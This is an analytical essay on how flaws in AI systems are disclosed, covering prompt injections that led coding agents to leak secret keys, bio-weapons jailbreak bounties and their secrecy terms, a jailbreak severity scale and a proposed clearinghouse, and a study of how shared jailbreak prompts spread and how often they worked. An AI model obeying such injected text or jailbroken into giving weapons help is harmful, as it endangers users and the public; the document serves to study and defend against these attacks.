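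Publication doesn't always produce a fix. In December 2025 the security company Mindgard told the makers of Cursor, an AI coding tool, that opening a folder of code could silently run a hostile program stored inside it. This was an ordinary software flaw that didn't involve a prompt. More than six months and nearly 200 releases later, Cursor had not fixed it, according to Mindgard's *Does This Sound Like an Acceptable Zero Day Response?*. Mindgard then published the details, and Cursor finally gave a detailed public response, saying that the problem fell outside its definition of a security issue and that customers were responsible for assessing the code they opened.

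The Grok and Notion cases support immediate publication less than they seem to. Both flaws were architectural, and Bargury would report flaws of that kind privately. PromptArmor wrote that the point of its attack was how data escaped, and that how the hostile text got in was secondary. Adversa AI likewise recommended controls in the software around the model. Both companies reported privately before publishing. Their experience is a reason to publish when a developer does nothing, but it doesn't show that they should have skipped the private report.

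Rehberger's later work supports Bargury better. In August 2025 he published a report almost every day on flaws in AI tools, most of which were open to prompt injection. Willison (2025) found in *The Summer of Johann* that developers had fixed some of the flaws, but that an alarming number remained after 90 or 120 days. Fixing most of those seemed likely to make the tools much less useful. The developers had in effect chosen to keep the risk, and their users didn't know about it for three or four months. Still, someone who finds a flaw often can't tell in advance whether the developer will decline to fix it, and a private report is one way to find out.

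### Deadlines as a source of pressure

Coordinated disclosure also pressures a developer if the finder publishes on the planned date even when no fix is ready. The developer then faces the same bad publicity as under immediate publication, but has a chance to protect its users first. Barton-Cooper and Gleave recommend a limited embargo of this kind.

When the date arrives, the finder can still leave out the attack string. Adversa published an explanation, advice for defenders and a partly redacted video of Grok leaking data, but withheld the working attack text. The video is the kind of vivid demonstration Bargury wants. People can use it to decide whether to keep using Grok on unfamiliar web pages, and companies that run their own agents can follow Adversa's advice to require confirmation before an agent contacts a new site.

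A deadline works only if the developer cares about the publicity. Many of Rehberger's deadlines passed without a fix, and Grok was still vulnerable when Adversa went public. Releasing the string would add pressure because the developer would have to expect attacks as well as criticism. But it would do so by putting users in danger, and the added pressure would achieve nothing if the developer had no fix.

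A deadline leaves users uninformed until it expires. A first-day warning about which feature to switch off would partly solve this problem and meet much of Bargury's demand for informed choice. But it would not let outsiders check a developer's claim that the flaw is harmless or already fixed. That may require giving the exact string to someone other than the developer.

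## The case for leaving publication to the developer

OpenAI and Anthropic run bug bounties that pay outsiders who report jailbreaks that extract help with biological weapons, but only if the finder first signs a non-disclosure agreement. The developer then decides what to publish, and it can keep the jailbreak secret even after fixing it.

According to Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024), no technology company had a formal process for paying independent researchers to find safety flaws in chatbots' answers until Anthropic began testing one in August 2024.

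### Why a weapons jailbreak might stay secret

To prove that a weapons jailbreak works, the finder has to obtain detailed answers to harmful questions, so the finder's report contains those answers as well as the attack string. Publishing the answers is just as dangerous after the developer blocks the string. This is the best reason to keep a report secret even after a fix, but it doesn't apply to most other bypasses.

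The public also has little use for the exact attack string. Bargury wants people to see successful attacks so that they can decide which risks to accept. Someone who hears that an email assistant is vulnerable can switch it off, but users can't change a setting to protect themselves from a stranger who gets weapons advice from a chatbot.

A private programme also lets the developer choose who does the testing. Anthropic gives participants the harmful biological questions that their jailbreaks must get answered, which it could hardly do if anyone could join. In return, participants get permission to test, which is valuable because, as Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out, probing a model for harmful answers breaks developers' usage policies, and the usual legal protections for security researchers may not cover such testing.

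Vetting may also keep the number of reports manageable. GitHub, Microsoft's site for storing and sharing code, split its bug bounty program into a public and a private scheme in July 2026 after receiving a large number of AI-generated reports (Hale, 2026, *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*). But a developer that selects people by affiliation and experience may turn away a talented amateur who already has a working jailbreak.

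Supporters also argue that a bounty competes with criminal buyers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report Anthropic's warning that, without a legitimate channel that pays well, a malicious researcher may have a reason to sell a jailbreak on the black market. Anthropic writes in a report on its safeguards that it pays outside firms to watch public forums and black markets for signs of jailbreaks.

Neither source gives a black-market price, so it is hard to know whether the bounties are large enough to compete. OpenAI offers $50,000 for a biological jailbreak. *OpenAI Expands AI Security Testing and Raises Bug Bounties* (Ticong, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the company raised its top reward for exceptional critical flaws in its ordinary security to nearly $172,000.

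Competition with criminals to buy jailbreaks is a reason to pay researchers, but it doesn't justify stopping them from publishing. A developer could pay for a jailbreak and still let the finder describe it after a fix. A non-disclosure agreement probably wouldn't deter someone willing to sell weapons jailbreaks to criminals.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic require

In July 2026 OpenAI (2026) turned a temporary bounty for its GPT-5.5 model into a permanent private programme covering GPT-5.6 and later models, and doubled the reward for a universal jailbreak from $25,000 to $50,000. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), the application page for the earlier version, required a single prompt to get answers to five biological safety questions, starting from a clean chat and without setting off moderation.

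Anthropic's programme covers universal jailbreaks that get past its Constitutional Classifiers, the guardrails that screen Claude's conversations for weapons content. According to Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, the company pays more the more detailed and accurate the extracted answers are. It grades them against an internal rubric, at its sole discretion.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
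|---|---|---|
| Top reward | $50,000 | $35,000 |
| How to join | Apply with name, affiliation and experience | Apply, then accept an invitation through HackerOne |
| What participants must keep secret | All prompts, model answers, findings and communications (April 2026 terms) | Jailbreaks, test questions, details of the models and safeguards, other participants' identities, and nearly everything else about the programme |
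| What they may say | The July 2026 announcement gives no list | That the programme exists and that they take part |
| After a fix | Still secret, as Barton-Cooper and Gleave read the terms | Still secret unless Anthropic expressly consents |

OpenAI's July announcement says that participants sign a non-disclosure agreement but doesn't spell out what it covers, so the table gives the April wording.

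Anthropic may use, store, share or publish anything participants submit, indefinitely and without further obligation to them. It could therefore publish a jailbreak that the participant who found it is not allowed to mention.

People who don't want to sign can still report some jailbreaks to Anthropic. Its *Public Vulnerability Reporting* page links to a form on which anyone can submit a biological jailbreak of Claude, though the page offers no payment and no timetable for a reply. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that a researcher outside the bounties has nowhere to safely disclose a weapons jailbreak directly to a developer, which is too strong for biological jailbreaks of Claude. Anthropic also has an open programme for cyber jailbreaks.

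OpenAI's public programme covers different flaws. The Safety Bug Bounty, which opened in March (OpenAI, 2026), accepts prompt injections that hijack a user's agent if the attack works at least half the time. It excludes jailbreaks and refers researchers to the private programmes for certain kinds of harm. It also rules out jailbreaks that only make a model use rude language, so the limerick in the opening example would not qualify for a reward.

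### Why Google treats jailbreaks as product feedback

In October 2025, Google launched a separate bounty for flaws in its AI products, with rewards of up to $20,000. The program excludes jailbreaks, prompt injections and alignment issues, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*. Google still encourages people to report these through its products.

The position goes back at least two years. In its first rules for AI reports, Google (2023) excluded cases in which a product answers a harmful question whose answer is already online. That exclusion is reasonable because such an answer adds little to what a search engine provides, but it doesn't cover a jailbreak that extracts something a novice could not easily find.

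*Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) quotes Google policies that give further reasons. Google says that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and that fully preventing jailbreaks may be "completely infeasible". This fits its statement, quoted earlier, that such problems need long-term work across several disciplines. A bounty suits a flaw that one team can fix, and Google doesn't think a jailbreak is that kind of flaw.

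The argument that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session holds for rude limericks but fails for weapons advice, which can harm other people. A better question is whether a fix is feasible, and Anthropic and Google answer it differently. In *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, Anthropic says it believes it can fix jailbreaks rapidly by generating artificial ones that resemble a newly discovered example and training a new classifier on them. If this works, one private report can help block many similar attacks. But blocking answers on a few weapons topics is a much narrower task than blocking every kind of harmful answer, so both companies could be right about their own problem.

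OpenAI once took a view close to Google's. Piao and colleagues quote its argument that model flaws were poorly suited to bounties because nobody could fix them directly. But OpenAI now pays for biological jailbreaks, presumably because it wants to know about the worst ones even if it can't prevent them all.

Google's approach does not bind finders to a non-disclosure agreement, but it also gives them no reliable way to start a disclosure window. When Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried the feedback buttons, they got no acknowledgement and had no way to track what happened next. An alternative form, for reporting illegal content, carried a warning that Google might take no action. A finder who used either would not know whether anyone had read the report or begun a fix.

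### How 264 AI vendors handle reports

Most AI companies' disclosure policies do not address jailbreaks. Piao and colleagues took 264 vendors from product lists published by Gartner, a market research firm. To find each vendor's policy, they checked bounty platforms, the vendor's website, search engines and the standard file where websites list security contacts. They found 168 policies or contact notices, searched these for AI terms and sorted the relevant passages by hand. Two of the researchers independently labelled the same 100 passages and agreed closely.

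| Finding | Count | Base |
|---|---|---|
| No public channel for reporting flaws | 96 (36%) | All 264 vendors |
| Policy mentions AI flaws | 48 (18%) | All 264 vendors |
| Prompt injection in scope | 10 (71%) | 14 mentions of it in policies |
| Jailbreaking in scope | 3 (27%) | 11 mentions of it in policies |

The last two percentages come from so few policies that three more vendors accepting jailbreaks would have raised the figure from 27% to 55%. Still, the gap between prompt injection and jailbreaking fits a wider pattern of vendors readily accepting AI flaws that break a familiar security rule. Every policy that mentioned unauthorised access to data accepted reports of it. Prompt injection often breaks that kind of rule by exposing one customer's data to somebody else, while a jailbreak gives users an answer they asked for.

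Among vendors that explained why they excluded some kind of AI flaw, eight cited a lack of demonstrable impact, seven said the model was behaving as expected, and only two said they could not patch the problem. Google and OpenAI mainly cite the difficulty of fixing jailbreaks, but most vendors that exclude AI flaws seem to doubt that the flaws matter.

The study probably understates how many reports companies accept. Piao and colleagues could not see the scope of private bounties, which OpenAI uses to handle biological jailbreaks. A policy may also cover AI in practice without mentioning it, as Cursor's did when the company patched a prompt injection flaw. The data end in August 2025, before OpenAI opened its public safety bounty.

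Only 8% of model makers lacked any reporting channel, a smaller share than in the sample as a whole. But only 56% of the policies that mentioned AI included guidelines on disclosure, so a finder could send a report to many of these companies without learning what they expected about publication. Leaving publication to the developer accomplishes little if the developer has no channel for reports or has never decided what it would publish.

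### Flaws that companies paid for but did not announce

In 2026 Aonan Guan, a security engineer, disclosed with help from two Johns Hopkins University researchers that hostile text on GitHub could make three AI agents leak secret keys. The agents were Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, Google's Gemini CLI Action and GitHub's Copilot Agent. SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* reports that all three companies confirmed the findings, and that Anthropic paid him $100, Google $1,337 and GitHub $500.

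The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties* reports that none of the three companies issued a public advisory or a CVE (an entry in the public catalogue of software flaws). Guan reported the Claude flaw in October 2025. Anthropic rated it critical, paid him in November and updated the security section of its documentation. GitHub first replied that the Copilot flaw was a known issue that it could not reproduce, then paid in March.

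The silence mattered because some users stay on an older version of such tools. Unlike people who use a hosted chatbot, they have to install updates themselves, and they need a reason to. Security teams rely on automated scanners that look for CVEs, which would not flag the old version without an entry.

The companies might reply that there was no complete fix to announce. GitHub classed the problem as a known architectural limitation. Guan told SecurityWeek that Google had added protective instructions to its agent's system prompt, and that Anthropic had removed its agent's access to one tool. He thought the attack on Anthropic's agent would still work in principle with a different string, though he had not tried a full bypass after the change.

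An advisory that omitted the attack strings would still have been useful, because it could have listed the affected versions and told users to keep secret keys away from any agent that reads strangers' text. The reasons for keeping weapons jailbreaks secret did not apply here, because the attack produced no dangerous knowledge and the people at risk could protect themselves. The payments are also hard to reconcile with the black-market argument, since a criminal who wants the keys would probably pay more than $100 for a critical flaw.

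The public learned of the flaws because Guan published them himself. If he had signed an agreement like the ones for biological jailbreaks, he would have needed the companies' consent to publish.

### Objections to permanent silence

Katie Moussouris, who set up Microsoft's first bug bounty, objects to non-disclosure agreements for people who report flaws. In remarks quoted by Barton-Cooper and Gleave, she asked why anyone would sign one "for the privilege of telling an organization what's wrong with them", perhaps without earning anything. She told Lawfare in an interview that she also wrote Microsoft's first formal disclosure policy, so she knows the company's side of the problem too.

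Her point about payment applies to the AI bounties. OpenAI's April terms offered $25,000 to the first person to find a universal jailbreak. Anyone who found another one later might receive a smaller award, at OpenAI's discretion, but was bound by the same confidentiality terms. Anthropic pays only for novel jailbreaks and decides which answers are harmful enough to count.

The complaint that bounties buy researchers' silence is older than AI bounties. Schneier (2020), in *Bug Bounty Programs Are Being Used to Buy Silence*, quoted an investigation by the security magazine CSO into the companies that run bounties for others. Some of their agreements barred researchers even from mentioning that a private bounty existed. Researchers were paid to stay silent and threatened with losing "safe harbor", a company's promise not to sue or prosecute a researcher who reports a flaw, if they spoke. Moussouris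 told CSO that investors' hopes of building a billion-dollar business were largely to blame.

Anthropic is less strict than that, since it lets participants say that they take part. But it doesn't let them reveal what they found, which undoes part of the compromise behind coordinated disclosure. *Everything Old Is New Again*, a talk at the 2025 USENIX Security conference, argued that contracts on bounty platforms are bringing back the restrictions that this compromise had ended.

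Secrecy also makes a developer's claims hard to check. Kuszmar said publicly that a jailbreak Anthropic had marked "resolved" still worked. A bounty participant who found the same thing would need Anthropic's permission to say so. Barton-Cooper and Gleave add that developers grade submissions themselves and have reason to understate the severity of the flaws reported, because they like to advertise models that have withstood outside testing.

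The agreements may even lead to more publication. Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe largely critical reactions on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 bounty. One person there called the work "very much within my areas of interest" but said signing such an agreement was a lot to ask. Many jailbreakers post their findings on X instead. Forum comments can't show how many capable people stay away, but anyone who does may publish without warning the developer.

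The best reply to Moussouris is that a weapons bounty differs from the software bounties she has in mind. Participants receive dangerous questions and produce dangerous answers, so the agreement protects more than the company's reputation. Nobody has to join, and someone who finds a biological jailbreak of Claude can report it through Anthropic's public form instead. A blanket rule is also safer than asking each participant to judge what is harmless to reveal, since a mistake could give someone weapons instructions.

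This reply justifies keeping the questions, the full prompts and the model's answers secret permanently, but not forbidding participants to say that a jailbreak existed, how serious it was or whether the fix worked. Disclosing these facts could encourage attackers to look for a similar jailbreak. That is a reason to wait for the fix, but Anthropic's rule continues after it.

Silence towards other developers is even harder to defend. Barton-Cooper and Gleave find it legally unclear whether a participant may warn a second company whose model has the same weakness. Someone who sells OpenAI a jailbreak that also works on Claude, for example, may be breaking the contract by telling Anthropic. They want agreements to explicitly allow such warnings, as well as reports to governments. Neither exception requires publishing anything.

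## The case for an outside coordinator

In June 2026 a US government order led Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5, its newest public model, over a jailbreak whose details were not public. Anthropic called the jailbreak minor, but the government treated it as serious, and no independent body was responsible for deciding who was right. Supporters of an outside coordinator want to create a body that would receive the exact attack string in confidence, judge its danger, tell every affected developer and decide when the finder may publish.

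### The suspension of Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June together with Mythos 5, which runs on the same underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Mythos had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of partners in Project Glasswing could use it for defensive cybersecurity work.

On 12 June, Amazon engineers gave the US Commerce Department a report on how to bypass Claude Fable 5's safeguards, according to the Miami Herald (2026). At 5:21 that afternoon, Anthropic received a directive that barred foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check its customers' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, describes the order as an escalation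 in US use of export controls on AI models.

Anthropic complied but objected the same day. According to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter gave no specific details of the concern, and officials had offered only verbal evidence. The company understood that the technique essentially involved asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. It had turned up a few minor, already known vulnerabilities, which other public models could find without any bypass. Anthropic argued that recalling models over findings like this would essentially halt new releases if governments did it to every company.

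By the end of the month, Anthropic had acknowledged in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that in one case Fable had also written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability, which the company's first statement had not mentioned. Anthropic had since given the same task to at least eight other models, including its own older Haiku 4.5, and all of them could write the same code. It had also trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless coding requests. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day.

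The comparison with weaker models is good evidence that the jailbreak was minor, but Anthropic ran the tests itself and badly wanted its product back. Outsiders could not repeat the tests without Amazon's prompts. Publishing the prompts would have let anyone check the result, but it would also have given everyone a working bypass before the new classifier was ready. If Anthropic was right, publishing would have done little harm, but someone had to know how severe the jailbreak was before deciding it was safe to publish.

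Anthropic concluded that the industry had no agreed way to describe a jailbreak's severity and that governments had no agreed standard for when to act.

### A severity scale for jailbreaks

In early July Anthropic published an early draft of a Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale that it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. The scale rates jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks, from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

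A grader scores the jailbreak on four criteria and adds the scores to get a provisional level. The right-hand column of the table shows how the criteria apply to a finder who posts a prompt after keeping it private.

| Criterion | What raises the score | Effect of posting the exact prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The jailbreak takes an attacker further beyond existing tools, including other AI models | None |
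| Breadth | The same technique works for more targets or kinds of attack | None |
| Ease of weaponization | Going from the technique to a working attack takes less effort and less skill with language models | May raise it, because readers no longer have to write the prompt |
| Discoverability | Attackers can obtain the technique more easily | Raises it to the maximum |

Graders can raise a jailbreak's provisional level but never lower it. They might raise it if a single output is dangerous enough, such as a new flaw in widely used software, or if the developer has no quick fix. But if the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0, however broad or easy it is.

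Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a flaw in common logging software that became public in December 2021. If someone had jailbroken a model that month and used it to find the flaw, when no other tool or model could, the jailbreak would have given an attacker something valuable and new, so it would get a high rating. A jailbreak that got a model to do the same thing today would be rated CJS-0, because every scanner already detects the flaw and the capability gain is therefore zero.

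A grade on this scale can therefore go out of date. As public tools improve, a withheld string may become less dangerous, which is a reason to delay publishing it even if the developer never fixes the flaw. The string can also become more dangerous if it still works on the developer's next, more capable model.

In a second published example, reported by Mitchell (2026) in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, Anthropic gave CJS-4 to a hypothetical prompt that people are sharing publicly and that disables safety behaviour across many offensive tasks. Suppose a trusted finder had told only the developer about this prompt. An attacker who got hold of it could do the same damage, but its discoverability score would be zero instead of the maximum, which would lower the total, perhaps by enough to bring the jailbreak down a level. By the same arithmetic, a finder who posts a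 private prompt can raise the jailbreak's severity score.

There are two exceptions. A technique so easy to find that it might as well be public gets the full discoverability score anyway, so withholding it doesn't lower its rating. A jailbreak with no capability gain stays at CJS-0 even after publication. Mitchell's example is a harmless SQL injection of the kind found in common tutorials.

The draft scores techniques, not strings, so publishing a technique raises discoverability to the maximum even if the finder withholds the string. The CNAS scale described earlier separates techniques from strings. On Anthropic's scale, withholding the string can help only by reducing ease of weaponization, and only if writing a working prompt from the technique takes some skill.

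If a rating takes secrecy into account, a powerful jailbreak that only three people know about may get a lower grade than an equally powerful one on social media, and a single leak would raise that grade overnight. A coordinator would do better to record two grades, one for the present and one that would apply if the string became public.

Amazon's finding would probably have been rated CJS-0 if Anthropic's tests were sound, because weaker public models could do everything Fable did in the report. That rating would suit Anthropic, which drafted the scale. Amazon, which found the bypass, is also helping to write the scale, and that is some reassurance.

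Another scale, in 0DIN's *JEF Framework Expansion*, runs from 0 to 10 and depends partly on how much prohibited content a jailbroken model produces on set topics, which range from nerve agents to the text of Harry Potter. That component doesn't measure how much the answer adds to what an attacker could find elsewhere, so the two scales could rank similar jailbreaks quite differently. In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, proposed a rating system modelled on the standard severity score for software flaws, according to Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*. The system covers capability gain, scope and ease of use, which are close to three of Anthropic's criteria. The leading developers may therefore be moving towards a common scale, but developers would still have written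 it.

### Anthropic's programme for cyber jailbreaks

Alongside the scale, Anthropic opened an unpaid programme on HackerOne for reporting cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. Barton-Cooper and Gleave call it markedly more transparent than usual. Finders can publish once they have agreed the timing, and the programme explicitly allows them to report the same jailbreak to other affected companies.

The terms resemble those Anthropic already offered for ordinary security flaws. In its *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, Anthropic supports researchers' right to publish, asks them to coordinate the timing, and promises never to restrict reports about similar flaws in other companies' services. For jailbreaks, Anthropic also said it was creating a team to monitor the main submission channels around the clock. It promised to start deploying preliminary mitigations as soon as it confirmed a jailbreak of the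 most severe class, such as one attackers were already using to cripple power grids or banks.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave doubt that a difference in risk explains why Anthropic requires non-disclosure agreements in its weapons bounty but not for cyber jailbreaks. They think the suspension of Fable 5 gave the company a strong incentive to show that it could handle cyber jailbreaks credibly, and that it faced no such pressure over biological ones. The timing fits their explanation, although weapons reports do contain answers that stay dangerous after the jailbreak is fixed.

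Even the open programme leaves Anthropic to judge how severe each report is, and a finder has to agree the publication date with the company. If a jailbreak works on several developers' models, the finder has to negotiate a separate date with each company. If the first company to finish its fix then agrees to publication, the other companies' users are exposed. A coordinator could set one date for all of them.

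### The clearinghouse proposal

In August 2026 Barton-Cooper and Gleave proposed an independent clearinghouse for jailbreak reports. Gleave's organisation, FAR.AI, has had trouble getting developers to act, despite having personal contacts among them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that developers listen but dispute how severe its findings are, set their own timetables for updating safeguards and don't guarantee that they will do anything.

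The clearinghouse would have four jobs:

1. It would accept reports all year round from users and outside researchers, after checking who they are.
2. It would grade each report against a standard rubric, which all the leading developers would help to write. Outside specialists would check outputs that seemed to qualify as dangerous.
3. It would notify all affected developers and the relevant government bodies at the same time, under a limited embargo. It would also help developers share fixes, for example by hosting data for training classifiers.
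4. After the embargo it would help finders publish with credit and pay them a bounty from the developers' money. It would also publish figures for each model on how often people jailbreak it, how severe the jailbreaks are and how long the fixes take.

Finders would still sign non-disclosure agreements, but of the narrower kind described earlier, which would keep full prompts confidential even after the embargo. The clearinghouse would therefore decide when a description appears, and the exact string might never be published. Publishing a grade and a repair time would partly make up for this, since readers could learn from someone other than the developer how serious the jailbreak was and how long the fix took.

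A clearinghouse might have shortened the argument over Fable 5. Amazon could have sent the prompts to the clearinghouse, whose staff could have run them on other companies' models and published a grade without revealing the prompts. But the government would have heard about the jailbreak at the same time as Anthropic, perhaps before anyone had finished testing. The proposal does not require officials to wait for a grade or to agree with it.

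Checking identities would keep some malicious people out, but it would also deter finders who work under pseudonyms, such as Pliny the Liberator. They are often the ones who now post jailbreaks on social media. Someone who would not give OpenAI their real name may not want to give it to a clearinghouse that OpenAI helps to fund.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave also suggest a step that needs no new institution. Each developer would publish a grading rubric detailed enough for an expert to apply, and ideally finders could appeal to an independent specialist. A developer could overrule the specialist only with its leadership's approval, and would have to count the case in published statistics. This would address the complaint about self-grading while sending the string to one extra person instead of a central office, but it would not help a finder who has to notify six developers.

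### What the British agencies recommended

Two British government bodies, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and the AI Security Institute (AISI), had raised some of these problems in September 2025. Their joint post, the AI Security Institute's *From bugs to bypasses*, explored how far the methods of software disclosure could help with AI safeguards. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* summarises its advice to anyone starting a disclosure programme:

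- Define the scope clearly, so that participants know what counts as success.
- Review the system internally and deal with the weaknesses this finds before inviting outsiders in.
- Make reports easy to track and reproduce, for instance with unique identifiers and tools for copying and sharing them.

The agencies broadly welcomed the bounties OpenAI and Anthropic had launched, but warned that sorting and managing reports could take a lot of work. They also thought that a developer needed good basic security first, and that a programme did not automatically make a model safer. These warnings apply more strongly to a clearinghouse, because it would receive reports about every company's models and need enough specialists to grade them.

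The agencies left several questions open. One was how to judge a bypass without knowing where people will use the model, since the same hostile text may do nothing in a simple chatbot but lead to stolen messages when an email assistant reads it. Anthropic's scale partly answers this, but only for cyberattacks. Another was how organisations could work together on attacks that transfer from one model to another, and the clearinghouse is an answer to that. The agencies also left open how public such programmes should be.

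### One report for many recipients

Longpre and colleagues worked on the narrower problem of getting one report to everyone who needs it. The 12 reporting systems they surveyed had little in common. Three allowed anonymous reports, and eight coordinated with other organisations. The forms ranged from 7 to 53 fields.

People who receive reports said it was critical to know whether a finder had already published the flaw or was about to. Only CERT/CC's and Google's forms collected this information. Its absence from the other forms matters a great deal for attack strings, because a developer can take a few days to block a private string but needs to block a public one immediately.

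Between June and August 2025, the researchers consulted experts from 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Finders wanted a short form, while recipients wanted enough detail to reproduce the flaw. The resulting open-source system, FLARE-AI, is designed to satisfy both groups. It has six required fields and up to 30 in all, and it shows finders only the questions relevant to their case. The first questions establish whether the flaw has already caused harm and whether somebody could use it maliciously. A third identifies child sexual abuse material, which can be illegal even to possess, and the system directs people to report that elsewhere.

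FLARE-AI then produces a report in a standard format that other organisations' software can read. Finders can download it and handle the disclosure themselves, or send it to recipients they choose from dozens of developers, security agencies and flaw databases. If a report names a particular model, the system automatically identifies the developer and other relevant organisations. Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe FLARE-AI, released in July 2026, as a first step towards their clearinghouse, because it can pass reports directly into CERT/CC's coordination process.

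On its own, FLARE-AI does much less than a clearinghouse would. It makes notification easier, but it does not grade jailbreaks or get several companies to agree on a date. There is also little evidence yet about its effects. Security researchers tried early versions by reporting real flaws they had already found, and their comments led to improvements in the form. Longpre and colleagues leave it to later work to measure whether the system leads to more reports or helps recipients deal with them faster.

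### The danger of a central store

A body that collects working attack strings is an obvious target for theft. Longpre and colleagues warn that centralising information about flaws could attract attackers who want unpatched ones. FLARE-AI reduces this risk by not storing reports centrally.

A clearinghouse could hardly avoid handling exact attack strings. Its staff would have to run a string to grade it, and run it again to see whether a fix worked. The British agencies recommend reports that are easy to reproduce, and such reports would normally include the exact text. The shared data for training classifiers could amount to a collection of attacks, some of which might still work on models whose developers had not yet blocked them.

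Developers and bounty platforms already hold strings like these, so the risk of theft isn't new. But a break-in at the clearinghouse could expose attacks on every developer's models instead of just one developer's, already sorted by severity and mostly ready to paste.

If the clearinghouse deleted each string once all the affected developers had fixed the problem, it could not check later that the fix still held. Kuszmar's complaint that a "resolved" jailbreak worked again on Claude shows why somebody should check. As a compromise, the clearinghouse could keep old strings offline and let developers hold the training data.

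### How wider notification can go wrong

Telling more organisations about a string also gives it more chances to leak. Suppose each recipient has a 2% chance of leaking it, independently of the others. CERT/CC notified seven companies about the jailbreaks in its April 2025 note, and with seven recipients the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.98⁷, or about 13%. Nobody knows the true rates, but adding several government agencies would raise the risk further.

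Leaving a company out is also risky, because its users stay exposed for as long as the string works on its model. The coordinator could limit both risks by telling every developer the class and severity of the jailbreak, but sending the string only to those whose models it affects. Identifying those models would require testing the string on every developer's models, which their usage policies may not currently allow.

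The Fable 5 case shows that notifying the government can do harm even when nothing leaks. Anthropic's customers lost access because of how the government acted on a report, not because criminals obtained Amazon's prompts. A developer that expects a shutdown may want time to investigate before any official hears of a jailbreak, and it would lose that time if officials were told at the same time. Anthropic has nevertheless promised to notify the relevant US officials quickly of significant jailbreaks and to share its new safeguards for independent testing.

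### Why developers might refuse to take part

No developer has to join a clearinghouse, and some may have legal reasons to stay out. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who warned in 2024 that fear of lawsuits can deter developers from documenting their models' risks, because the record might help plaintiffs prove negligence. They also note that in April 2026 OpenAI testified in favour of SB 3444, a bill to limit liability for mass harm from advanced AI, and retreated after a public backlash. This shows that OpenAI cares about liability, but not that any company has ignored a jailbreak report because of it.

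A clearinghouse would record the date it told each developer about each jailbreak, so a company could no longer avoid creating evidence by leaving a report unanswered. This is good for the public but gives the company a reason to oppose the scheme. Smaller developers might stay out because of the cost. Longpre and colleagues expect larger organisations to find it easier to connect their systems to machine-readable reports.

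Even if the developers join a clearinghouse, depending on them could weaken it. They would pay for the bounties and help write the rubric, so they could threaten to leave if the clearinghouse's grades embarrassed them. Public money would reduce that problem, and a law could require every leading developer to take part. Anthropic itself says that rules on these matters should be written into strong regulation and applied equally to all of these developers.

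Without such a law, a coordinator can still notify a company that has not joined and publish, as CERT/CC did in April 2025. But it can't make the company fix anything. SpaceXAI, which sent Barton-Cooper only an automated response, might treat a coordinator's message the same way. The coordinator could then warn the public on a date it had announced in advance, giving the model's name and the severity but not the attack string.

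## How published attack strings are collected and reused

Collections of attack strings start with ordinary posts. Someone shares a working string on a forum, others copy it to other sites, and a website or research team adds it to a list. Some lists sort the strings by target. People then build the strings into tools, reword them automatically or try them on new models. Researchers have documented the early steps well, mostly with data from 2023, but have found far less evidence that copied strings led to harm.

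### The JailbreakHub study of 2023

For *Do Anything Now* (2023), Shen, Chen and colleagues collected 15,140 prompts that people had shared online between December 2022 and December 2023. The prompts came from 14 sources, including Reddit forums, Discord servers and prompt-sharing websites. The researchers identified 1,405 of them as jailbreaks, mainly from the tags users had given them. They called their system for collecting and testing these prompts JailbreakHub.

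Of the 803 accounts that shared jailbreaks, 632 did so only once. But 28 accounts shared them over more than 100 days, averaging nine each. The most active account, on Discord, shared 36 in 250 days and quickly adapted its prompts from GPT-3.5 to newer models such as GPT-4 and Google's Bard.

To trace copying, Shen and colleagues compared the wording of all 1,405 jailbreaks and sorted similar ones into 131 groups. About nine in ten groups were small. On average, two accounts shared the prompts in a small group, on two sources over 42 days. For large groups, the averages were 24 accounts, seven sources and 208 days.

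The earliest and most widespread family of jailbreaks first appeared on a Reddit forum on 8 January 2023. Variants reached other Reddit forums and Discord about a month later. Websites usually came last, an average of 23 days after Reddit or Discord, but from September 2023 they supplied about three-quarters of the jailbreaks.

Some jailbreakers on Discord asked others not to post one family of prompts publicly, to avoid detection, and that family took 142 days to reach Reddit. These users evidently thought that a string would stop working sooner if it were made public.

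The jailbreaks averaged 555 tokens, so two people are unlikely to have written closely matching ones independently, and the similar wording is good evidence of copying. Who copied whom is inferred from the dates, and an earlier post in a private group could overturn that inference.

The researchers then tested five prompts from each of the 11 largest families, pairing every prompt with 390 forbidden questions and asking each question five times. GPT-3.5 answered 41% of the questions when asked directly and 68.5% with a jailbreak prompt attached. The most effective prompt worked 99.8% of the time. Five prompts worked more than 95% of the time on both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the earliest of these had been online for over 240 days.

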